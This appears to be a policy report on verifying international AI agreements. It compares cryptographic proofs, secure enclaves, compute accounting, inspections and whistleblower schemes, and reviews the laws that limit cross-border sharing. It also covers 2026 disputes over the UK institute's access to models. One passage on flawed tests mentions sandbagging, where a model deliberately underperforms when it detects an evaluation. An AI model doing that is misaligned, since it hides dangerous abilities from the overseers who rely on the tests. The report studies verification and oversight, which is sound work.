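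*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard audit tests on Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. This is probably the most useful method now available to a national authority examining its own country's companies.

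This kind of proof is much weaker between rival states, because it depends entirely on the chipmaker's certificate. A chipmaker that kept copies of the keys, or certified a false one, could sign a result for a test that never took place. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and the US government might order them to help. A Chinese verifier would have good reason to worry about that, as an American one would about chips from Huawei. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. Inspecting the chips would not solve this problem, because Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of an advanced chip after manufacture, except perhaps by methods that destroy it.

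Physical attacks are the other danger. In 2025, several university teams showed that someone with physical access to a server and fairly inexpensive equipment could extract secrets from protected processors, sometimes including the keys that sign attestations. Chipmakers generally do not promise that their processors will resist such attacks. A company renting a server from a reputable cloud provider may accept that risk, but a state that wants to cheat may own the building and can work on the machine for as long as it likes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that confidential computing would withstand every state-level attacker.

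### Two states and one limit

Suppose two states have agreed to use no more than 100 units of training compute a year between them. State A has used 60 and state B has used 30, and neither wants to tell the other its figure. Even the total would reveal too much, because each state could subtract its own figure to find the other's. They need to learn only whether the total exceeds 100.

In a garbled circuit, one form of secure multi-party computation, State A writes the question as a circuit of simple logic gates. It generates two random codes for every wire, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. It encrypts each gate so that a pair of incoming codes unlocks only the correct outgoing code. Then it sends B the encrypted circuit and the codes for the number 60, which look random to B.

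B also needs the codes for the number 30, but asking for them openly would reveal the number to A. A procedure called oblivious transfer lets B receive the code it chooses for each binary digit without A learning which one it chose. B then works through the circuit, seeing only random codes until the last gate gives the answer "no", which B passes to A. For 40-digit binary numbers, the encrypted circuit takes up about 2.5 kilobytes, and the whole exchange takes well under a second.

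State A still learns from the answer that B used at most 40 units, because a larger figure would have broken the limit. If A could repeat the exchange with false inputs, it could halve the range each time and find B's exact figure in seven runs. The two states should therefore run the exchange only once a year, using figures they have already committed to.

The basic version also assumes that both sides follow the procedure. State A could build a circuit that reveals B's number instead of comparing the total with the limit. To prevent this, A can build many copies and let B open some at random, much as inspectors would choose which warhead-measuring boxes to take apart. This adds computation, but a single sum would still need little. State B gets the answer first and could stop before passing it on, so the agreement should treat an unexplained stop as a failure to report.

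Danish farmers used the technique in 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet without revealing their individual bids, and employers in Boston have used it to combine salary data and measure pay gaps.

Running an AI model this way is possible but very slow. *PUMA* (2023), by Ye Dong and colleagues, took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of 7 billion parameters. Generating 200,000 tokens at that speed would take nearly two years. For now, the method is much better suited to computing totals and making comparisons than to testing models.

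### A data centre that neither side controls

Because neither state trusts the other's buildings, Harack and colleagues propose that the two states jointly build, maintain and guard a neutral data centre, and use it only for sensitive checks. Both would inspect the hardware before it was installed and monitor it continuously afterwards.

Each state's data centres would produce commitments to the models, code and data they used. To check a model, the developer's state would send the encrypted weights to the neutral centre. The centre would compare them with the earlier commitment and run the other state's secret tests on them. Neither state would see the other's data, and the centre would release only the result.

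The commitments could come from the confidential computing features of the AI chips, or from special network devices that hash all the traffic between chips. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the states could make them together in an older factory and avoid relying on one country's chipmaker. Harack and colleagues think such hardware might take only several months of focused work, although they admit that the cost and difficulty of installing it widely are unknown. The states could also use both methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems.

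Testing a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits in the memory of eight current high-end chips. The neutral centre could therefore begin as a few racks of computers, which would be much easier to guard than a commercial data centre.

A state could use the tests themselves to spy. It might submit a program described as a biological test that actually searches the training data for military material. Harack and colleagues suggest checking the tests with meta-evaluations, which would show that private test code and questions do what their owner claims, though they accept that such checks may never be perfect. Limiting the tests' output also helps. A plain pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information, so 1,000 tests could reveal no more than 125 bytes. That is tiny compared with the model's weights, but enough to reveal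 a few important facts about how a developer built the model.

Choosing a location is a harder problem because this method moves secrets out of their owner's control. If relations broke down, the host country could seize the building with the other side's weights inside. A third country might be a more acceptable host, and the machines could erase their keys if someone breaks in. In two-layer oversight, national authorities could carry out most tests at home and use the neutral centre only for disputed results or the most dangerous models.

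Nobody has built such a centre. Harack and colleagues think the scheme could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but they list a realistic plan for the centre as research still to be done. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until there has been substantial progress. Experts also disagree about verification hardware. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, some think reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

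### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What the sender passes on | What the receiver learns | What it must trust | Cost in late 2026 | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or hash tree | 32 bytes; another 640 and the entry itself to prove one entry in a million | That a record existed by a certain date, then whatever the sender opens | The hash function | Almost nothing | Fixing the weights of a model |
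| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof, about 19 MB for 1,024 tokens in FlashProve | Whether the statement is true | Cryptography and the proof software | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time | Replies from a 400-billion-parameter model |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted inputs and a signed result | The result | The chipmaker, its government and whoever guards the machine | A few per cent of extra time | Standard tests on an open model |
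| Secure multi-party computation | Encrypted messages | The joint answer and what follows from it | Cryptography and its own computers | Very low for a sum; minutes per token for a small model | Slow text generation |
| Mutually verified data centre | Encrypted weights and tests | Pass or fail | Jointly inspected hardware and joint guards | Unknown | None |

Commitments take little enough effort to require from the first day, and the other methods depend on them. An authority can use enclaves inside its own country now, while proofs improve. Multi-party computation is ready for the few questions that involve only totals. Rival states that want to test each other's most capable models would probably need the neutral data centre, because enclaves require too much trust and proofs cannot yet handle these tests.

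### True statements about the wrong data

A developer could commit to a harmless model, prove that it passed the biological test and then sell a different one, and the proof would still be valid. An enclave or a neutral data centre would also correctly report a pass, because each tests the weights it receives. Similarly, if state B entered 10 units of compute instead of 30, the two states would get a result computed correctly from a false number.

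Proofs of individual replies can close part of this gap. If customers and evaluators check replies against the same commitment, they know the same model produced them. Anthropic suggests in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. But outsiders receive no replies from a model that a company uses only internally, and a developer will not volunteer a proof about a model it is hiding.

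The test may also be flawed. Its questions may be too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, or a model may deliberately answer badly when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might also refuse to answer even though a little retraining would bring out the ability. Baker and colleagues stress that confirming a score is below a limit does not show whether the limit addresses the danger, which takes a separate analysis. Because the compliance report includes the test's version number, if experts later find a fault in version 3, other countries can see which models passed only that version and ask for a new test.

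## Checking that national reports are true and complete

A report with a valid signature and valid proofs can still mislead the international body, because the national authority behind it may be mistaken, captured or complicit. A mistaken authority has missed something or believed a developer's lie, and will usually correct the error once someone points it out. A captured authority has come to serve the company it supervises, so its errors keep favouring that company. A complicit authority is helping its own government hide a project and may also forge the files behind the report, so the international body needs evidence the authority never handled to catch it.

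When a breach is discovered, it may be unclear whether the national authority knew about it. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties as a clue. A host government should notice a breach on its territory sooner than foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report a large hidden data centre suggests that it was involved. The clue is weaker if the authority is small and overworked, because it might have missed the breach.

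### Checking a random sample

The international body cannot recheck everything in an authority's log of tests, chips and training runs, but it can recheck a random sample. If a share p of the entries is false and inspectors check n of them:

Chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries in a log are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one false entry. This works about as well for a log of a million entries as for one of 10,000. But inspectors need more checks if false entries are rarer, about 3,000 for the same chance if one entry in 1,000 is false.

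The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a false entry when they examine it. If they recognise only half of the false entries they examine, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls to 78%. The authority also has to commit to its log before it learns which entries the inspectors have chosen.

Sampling works less well for the compliance report itself, which might have 40 lines a quarter. If one line is false, checking ten gives only a 25% chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore check the lines on the most dangerous models every time, and sample the much longer logs behind the report.

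Inspectors cannot find an unrecorded activity by checking the log, even if they check every entry. They have to start from something else, such as the chips, the electricity or the people involved. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that do this: security features inside AI chips, taps on the networks between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could cover both declared and undeclared computing, so inspectors could find through one layer what they missed through another.

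### Accounting for the chips' time

Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% of their full speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the declared work adds up to about the same figure, the chips had little time for anything else. Like the plutonium balance in nuclear safeguards, this compute accounting can miss an amount smaller than its margin of error. A 10% error is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a training run large enough to fall under the EU's strictest duties could go undetected.

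An error of that size could easily arise because the 40% is only an estimate. Baker and colleagues report that actual use ranges from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's capacity, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. If a developer declares 40% and its engineers achieve 44%, the accounts still balance and the developer has 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to spare.

Inspectors could reduce the risk of missing undeclared work by assuming that every developer uses its chips very efficiently, but less efficient developers would then appear to be cheating even if they were honest. The chips in the example supply 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors assume that the developer used 50% of the chips' capacity, they would expect the declared work to take only 173 million chip-hours. A developer that really achieved 40% could not account for the other 43 million. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming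 the best rate achievable in practice and helping developers reach it. That would be a lot to ask of a rival state, because it would be making the other side's developers more productive.

#### Narrowing the error

The accounts in this example would have to be accurate to about 3% to bring the error below 10^25 FLOP. Measuring power at each chip would help, because a meter for the whole building also counts cooling and other equipment. The number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy would still depend on the type of calculation, the chip's speed and its temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

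Inspectors could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. This might reveal that a developer had found a more efficient method, because the new method could change the pattern.

Keeping separate accounts for each part of a site would reduce the effect of random errors. If inspectors balance the accounts of 100 halls of 1,000 chips each, and each hall has an independent error of 10%, the error on the total is only 1%, or 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. But a wrong assumption about efficiency shifts every hall's figure in the same direction, so the resulting errors do not average out.

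The other option is to set the threshold above the error in the accounts. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be about three times the error in this example. That limit would not stay safe for long, because doubling the number of chips doubles the error in FLOP, and better algorithms let a developer do more with any computing it hides. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

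### Repeating part of a training run

A developer could also declare a fictitious job to account for chip-hours it spent on something else. Inspectors can test for this by repeating part of the declared training, using a method called proof-of-learning.

During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data it used in each interval between snapshots. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random. For each one, they load the first snapshot, train on the recorded data and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. They would do this on computers that both sides trust, such as ones in a neutral data centre. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer invented 5% of them, repeating 60 gives inspectors a 95% chance of including an invented one and takes 6% of the original computation.

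Rounding makes a chip's results vary slightly from one run to the next, so inspectors have to accept a near match. This leaves some room to fabricate snapshots. Researchers have developed extra tests that catch known types of fakes, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that current schemes are not provably secure and rates the method as still needing research.

Exact repetition looks more feasible for a finished model that is answering users. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of variation and a remedy for each, such as recording the random choices and calculating in whole numbers. This requires someone to store users' prompts. They estimate that storage would add 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model, but privacy is a difficulty because the prompts may contain medical records or state secrets. They suggest keeping the prompts for only a few days, or keeping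 a sample that inspectors pick by hash without seeing the text.

### Sensors and meters in the data centre

A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors check whether the sample fits the declared work. The most thorough taps would cover every connection between individual chips. Those connections are proprietary, and some are in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Taps placed further from the chips miss part of the traffic. Any tap also needs either unencrypted data or the decryption key, which could weaken the data centre's security.

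Power sensors are simpler to add to existing chips. Putting one on each chip would give the most accurate measurements but would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. Either way, the data centre's owner will worry that the devices could spy on its work or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues recommend that the devices have simple, openly published designs and no internet connection, and that both sides inspect them and take apart a random sample.

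A meter inside the chip could count operations directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which 10,000 security circuits would take up less than 1% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. Nobody has yet shown a working prototype, and manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Sensors and repeated training runs only help at sites that inspectors know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to look for unknown sites, some of which don't need the suspected country's permission. The table lists these methods alongside the checks for known sites. Most of the readiness ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which based them on published studies rather than new tests.

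| Source | Readiness | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and sales records | Trade data usable now; a full registry soon | How many chips a country should have and who bought them | Secretly made chips, many older chips, and what any chip computes |
| Cloud-provider records | Usable now | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | Developers' own data centres and customers who use several providers |
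| Power data | Usable now for large sites | The rough size and activity of a site | Small clusters, and whether the work is AI |
| Satellite images | Usable now | Construction, cooling equipment and heat | Concealed sites and what happens inside a building |
| Chip location checks | Soon, using software | How far a chip can be from a known server | Chips that never answer, and what a chip computes |
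| Meters inside chips | Need research | The number of operations | Chips without a meter, and possibly tampering by a state |
| Network taps and power sensors | Need development and testing | Whether chip activity fits the declared work | Work small enough to fit inside the error |
| Repeating declared training | Needs research | Whether the training happened as described | Training that nobody declared |
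| Site visits | Usable now | The number of chips and the state of the sensors | Unknown sites and activity between visits |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with some preparation | False records, hidden projects and who ordered them | Small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | Usable now by states with strong agencies | Hidden sites and government plans | Evidence that other countries can check for themselves |

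Sales records are a good place to start because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips (below 14 nanometres) in 2023. Suppose manufacturers have sold 120,000 chips to buyers in a country. Its authority declares 100,000 and can show that owners destroyed another 5,000, so 15,000 are unaccounted for. At the same rate of use as before, those chips could do 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

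A registry would track each chip from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check that a random sample of registered chips is at the declared sites. Chips sold before the registry began are the main gap. Customs records might help fill it, for example by showing a surge in imports beyond what the declared data centres need.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a cryptographic challenge and times the answer. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

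Cloud records become more useful if software can tell which customers are training AI. In tests with cooperative operators, such software was 95% accurate. If it were wrong about 5% of ordinary jobs, it would raise 500 false alarms for every 10,000 of them. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

Power data is most useful for checking the largest sites. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, which would not stand out on a national grid. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips might need a thousand times as much. Climate simulations and other heavy computing can produce similar power data, and no published study has measured how often this would lead to false alarms.

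Infrared satellite images can show the heat from a data centre even when the building looks ordinary. Site visits need no new technology, and inspectors who come during construction can check for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues still treat satellites and searches for hidden sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. But hiding a site tends to require unusual construction and specialist contractors, so more people learn about it and one of them may disclose it.

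### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%. A government planning a violation will therefore keep the team small and choose people it trusts. Baker and colleagues expect automated AI research to reduce the number of people needed.

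A complicit state may be watching employees' computers, so an anonymous hotline is not enough. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant staff regularly visit an office that the verifying body has secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that whistleblowers do not stand out. Employees would read their employer's declarations about their work on a screen that officials from both sides cannot see, and would report anything false. Agreed limits on what they may disclose would let the inspectors learn that an entry is wrong without learning the training method behind it. This suits two-layer oversight well because it tests the national report and moves very little data.

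Rewards can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million after the bank paid a $415 million settlement. Rewards also attract false accusations, so an AI scheme should pay only after the information has been independently confirmed. A whistleblower who has exposed their own government may need asylum more than a reward.

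Interviews can uncover information that employees intend to hide. For example, inspectors might ask several employees the same narrow questions and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because they could be abused.

Intelligence agencies may have the best chance of finding a hidden site, and they don't need the host's consent. Countries with weaker agencies could rely partly on the United States and China, which each have good reason to look for the other's violations. But an agency often cannot reveal how it knows something, and a rival may exaggerate. The international body should therefore treat a tip as grounds for requesting a visit and base its findings only on evidence it has checked. Harack and colleagues also doubt that spying could provide a reliable, continuous account of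 the computing inside a rival's data centres.

If three sources each had a 50% chance of revealing a hidden data centre, and their failures were independent, at least one would reveal it 87.5% of the time. But a government that controls the customs office, the power grid and the staff's security clearances can make all three fail at once. Foreign manufacturers' sales records and other countries' satellites are especially valuable because that government does not control them.

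### Cases that are hard to check

#### Small clusters and distributed training

Small clusters can do a lot of computing given enough time. At 40% use, 1,000 chips of the kind in the example would reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine and a half months. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to thousands of chips running for months, because a lower limit would intrude on small businesses and eventually on people's own computers.

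Developers can also spread one training run over many places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the most advanced models. Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that it will, and conclude that checks would have to cover small data centres too. Shared cloud records could reveal a customer who divides a run among several providers. Tracking chips from the factory still works when the chips are far apart, and a scattered project may need more accomplices.

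The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller is more sceptical. He argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. This is a strong objection to rules for small models, but a weaker one to rules for frontier models as long as they need enormous clusters. That need could change within a decade.

#### Computing after training

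A threshold for training compute does not count inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions. Giving a model more computing time per answer can make it more capable without further training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so it would be too small to detect if the accounting had a 10% error. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold.

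Compute accounts can cover inference if they include all of a chip's time. They would show how much inference took place but not whether it was dangerous, so the rules would also need tests of what the model can do. Software can now distinguish training from inference, but the two may come to look more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found almost no published work on governing inference.

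#### Copied and open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove or forge the evidence of where a copy came from, and a stolen copy is just as hard to trace. None of the accounts described here cover someone who runs such a model on a few chips. The international body can still check that the developer tested the model before publishing it, and cloud records may reveal someone running a copy at scale. Frontier models' weights can take up terabytes, which may make a theft in progress easier to notice.

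#### Military sites

Few governments will let foreigners inspect the computers their armed forces use. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can see the chips without seeing weapons. They also propose research on data centres built into containers. Inspectors would check the containers before the armed forces moved them, along with monitoring devices, to a secret location. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI inside weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years of serious effort.

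### How long it would take and what it would cost

Harack and colleagues hope that rules on data centres can be verified within five years, but this depends partly on network devices that nobody has tried at scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious because it looks mainly at features built into chips. It estimates that meters would take five and a half to eight years to reach wide use, which would be between mid-2032 and 2035 if chipmakers began work at the start of 2027. It also estimates that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view, control over chip manufacturing could become too dispersed for such features to be imposed.

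Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is a good reason to prefer devices that fit the chips already in use. They found research grants of only $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading family of designs, and announcements in 2025 of another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly. The two layers of checks outside the chip therefore remain mostly untested, and for the next few years an agreement would have to rely heavily on sales records, site visits and people.

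### Dependence on chip-producing states

Most countries import their AI chips, so a chip registry or a meter built into the chips would depend on the few states that design and make them, above all the United States. Importers may suspect that the checks really serve American trade policy. They have most reason to worry about chips that stop working unless someone abroad renews a licence, because the issuer could cut off a country's computing during an unrelated dispute.

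One safeguard is to require several governments to approve any shutdown, although a majority could still use that power against a minority. Baker and colleagues outline an arrangement that seems better suited to reporting. A country's own chips would issue its licences, and the verifying body could see each licence but not refuse it. The body would learn which chips were in use without being able to switch any off. Countries could also rely more on external sensors they had helped design, and on site visits and whistleblower offices, which work regardless of who made the chips.

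Overly strict export controls by chip-producing states can also undermine the checks. A study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that such controls can push a rival to develop its own technology faster. The more of its own chips China makes, the less foreign manufacturers' sales records show about how many it has. A registry would then need Chinese factory records too, and China would have more reason to supply them if it received American and Taiwanese records in return.

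Countries with few chips have little influence over AI oversight, though models trained elsewhere affect them too. One way to involve them is to have them do some of the checking. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct its interviews, since a Chinese engineer may speak more freely to a Brazilian than to an American.

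## The law that permits, limits and protects sharing

A national authority can lack the legal right to send a report even when the report is true and complete. The authority gets most of its facts from companies, and the law usually forbids officials to share them unless another law allows it. Each member therefore needs a domestic law that permits the report, and the international body needs rules that bind it once it receives the report.

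### Trade secrets and state secrets

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authorisation can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed. Congress could therefore permit compliance reports by adding a sentence or two to a law. The EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive similarly allows laws under which companies give information to public authorities and those authorities pass it on.

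Such a law should come before the first report. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given a federal agency. The law guaranteed companies confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, and the court held that disclosing data from those years could be a taking of property that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for later data, because an amended law set out in advance what the agency might do with it. Before developers submit anything, an AI law should likewise list the fields that will be sent abroad.

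Governments, more than courts, decide whether state secrets can be shared. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to make damaging disclosures about defence or international relations without lawful authority, which the government can give. Treaties usually let a government withhold such material. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union says no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security, which leaves much of the judgement to the state.

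No major power is likely to sign an AI agreement without a similar exemption. The exemption does less damage if states must declare each use of it, as they must when they withdraw nuclear material for a submarine. Otherwise the international body cannot tell whether a state withheld an item or the item never existed.

### When looking at a file counts as an export

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign inspector who reads a controlled file in Washington has therefore received an export, even if the file never leaves the national authority's office. The authority would need a licence for the visit or would have to hide the controlled passages. A statement that a model passed its biological test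 is very unlikely to count as controlled technology, since it doesn't help anyone build anything, but a test transcript containing working attack code might.

The directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days in June 2026 took export control much further. It was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. The letter of 12 June required a licence for every foreign person in the world, although, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

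The letter also treated sending prompts to a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because users see the model's answers and never its weights or code. Harvard Law Review has the better argument under the current wording of the export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But the rules do not treat releasing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Congress could change the wording, and Mayer Brown points to a pending bill that would extend the controls to remote access.

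If access to an American model counts as an export, foreign examiners need an American licence just to put test questions to it. They would not need one to receive the US authority's finding, so the dispute over access gives both sides a practical reason to prefer compliance metadata.

### China's approval rule

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases and can lose their business licence. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so even a single line of metadata counts.

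An international AI body might not count as a judicial or law-enforcement body, but few Chinese companies would want to be the first to test that. The rule causes the most difficulty for designs in which cloud companies report directly to the international body, because each company would need approval. A report from the Chinese national authority is simpler, since the government would decide what to send.

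Other Chinese laws require operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China, and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Officials could classify a list of data centres as important data. These laws allow exports that the state approves, so they would not stop China from joining an agreement. But they would let China decide how much to disclose in each report, unless the agreement specified the reports' contents in advance.

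American audit inspectors faced similar restrictions for years because China would not let them read auditors' working papers for Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove such companies from American exchanges if inspectors could not check their auditors for three years in a row. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn the inspectors read the papers in Hong Kong. In December they reported complete access for the first time. China was willing to negotiate over its secrecy rules once refusal threatened its companies' American listings, but company accounts are much less sensitive than the weaknesses of a frontier model.

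### When a coded record is still personal data

EU data-protection law protects people, not companies, so it normally doesn't cover the code D-7K for a developer. But a report might also give the number of the evaluator who ran a test, or refer to a user harmed in an incident, and the law may still apply to those records even if a code replaces the person's name.

The Court of Justice examined this in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should be compensated. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. Five people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)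 agreed. A lower court ruled for the SRB, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

The Court held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so the comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key linking them to people. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether Deloitte had means it could reasonably use to identify who wrote them. The SRB's duty to inform people, however, depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so it had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could never have identified anyone.

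Suppose a French authority reports that "evaluator 112" tested a model. The record is personal data for the French authority, which holds the key linking the number to a person. It may be anonymous for the international body, unless that body also keeps a register of accredited evaluators and their numbers. If the body forwards the record to a country that has the register, the record is personal data there, and the body may become responsible for it too. In every case, the French authority should tell its evaluators where their records go.

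EU law restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations much as it restricts transfers to foreign countries. The judgment does not settle whether those restrictions apply when only the sender can identify the person, so a cautious authority will assume they do. The European Commission can declare an organisation's protection adequate, as it did for the European Patent Organisation in 2025. Public authorities can also agree on safeguards with each other, with a data regulator's approval. Naming the accredited laboratory in the report and leaving out the individual evaluator would be easier still.

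### What Article 78 of the AI Act allows

Article 78, the AI Act's main rule on confidentiality, requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. In certain police, border and asylum cases, an authority that has received confidential information must consult the authority that supplied it before disclosing it, but can disclose it even if the supplier objects.

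The fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. An international organisation does not clearly count as such an authority, so the EU could probably share more with American or Japanese regulators under this paragraph than with the international body. Permission to share with that body would have to come from a treaty or an amendment to the Act.

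### Memoranda between AI institutes

National AI institutes have mostly relied on memoranda of understanding, which generally create no legal duties. The British and American institutes signed an unusually ambitious one in April 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute says the two planned to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. It says its May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute covers research findings and good practice in evaluation.

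A memorandum between institutes also cannot bind the companies that own the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill. In September 2026 that goodwill conflicted with the wishes of the laboratories' own government.

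#### The American block on early access

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

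Nobody has published the September request or its exact date, and the administration cited no statute for it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls it an order, but most accounts describe a request. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that an executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. The September request therefore probably had no legal force of its own.

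The companies still had good reason to comply with the September request, because a laboratory that refused could reasonably expect an export-control letter like the one Commerce had sent Anthropic ten days after that executive order. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to act on the letter, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that the letter had needed no review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reports.

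The only model known to be affected was Claude Mythos 5.1, which the institute did not receive. It had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director had told a parliamentary committee about the lack of access earlier in September, before Politico's report, so the request may not have been the only cause. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

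The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal the next day. When Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

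Renewed access soon proved useful. On 1 December the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest hacking test in just over five hours, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). OpenAI says the institute tested a pre-release version. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to review their defences immediately.

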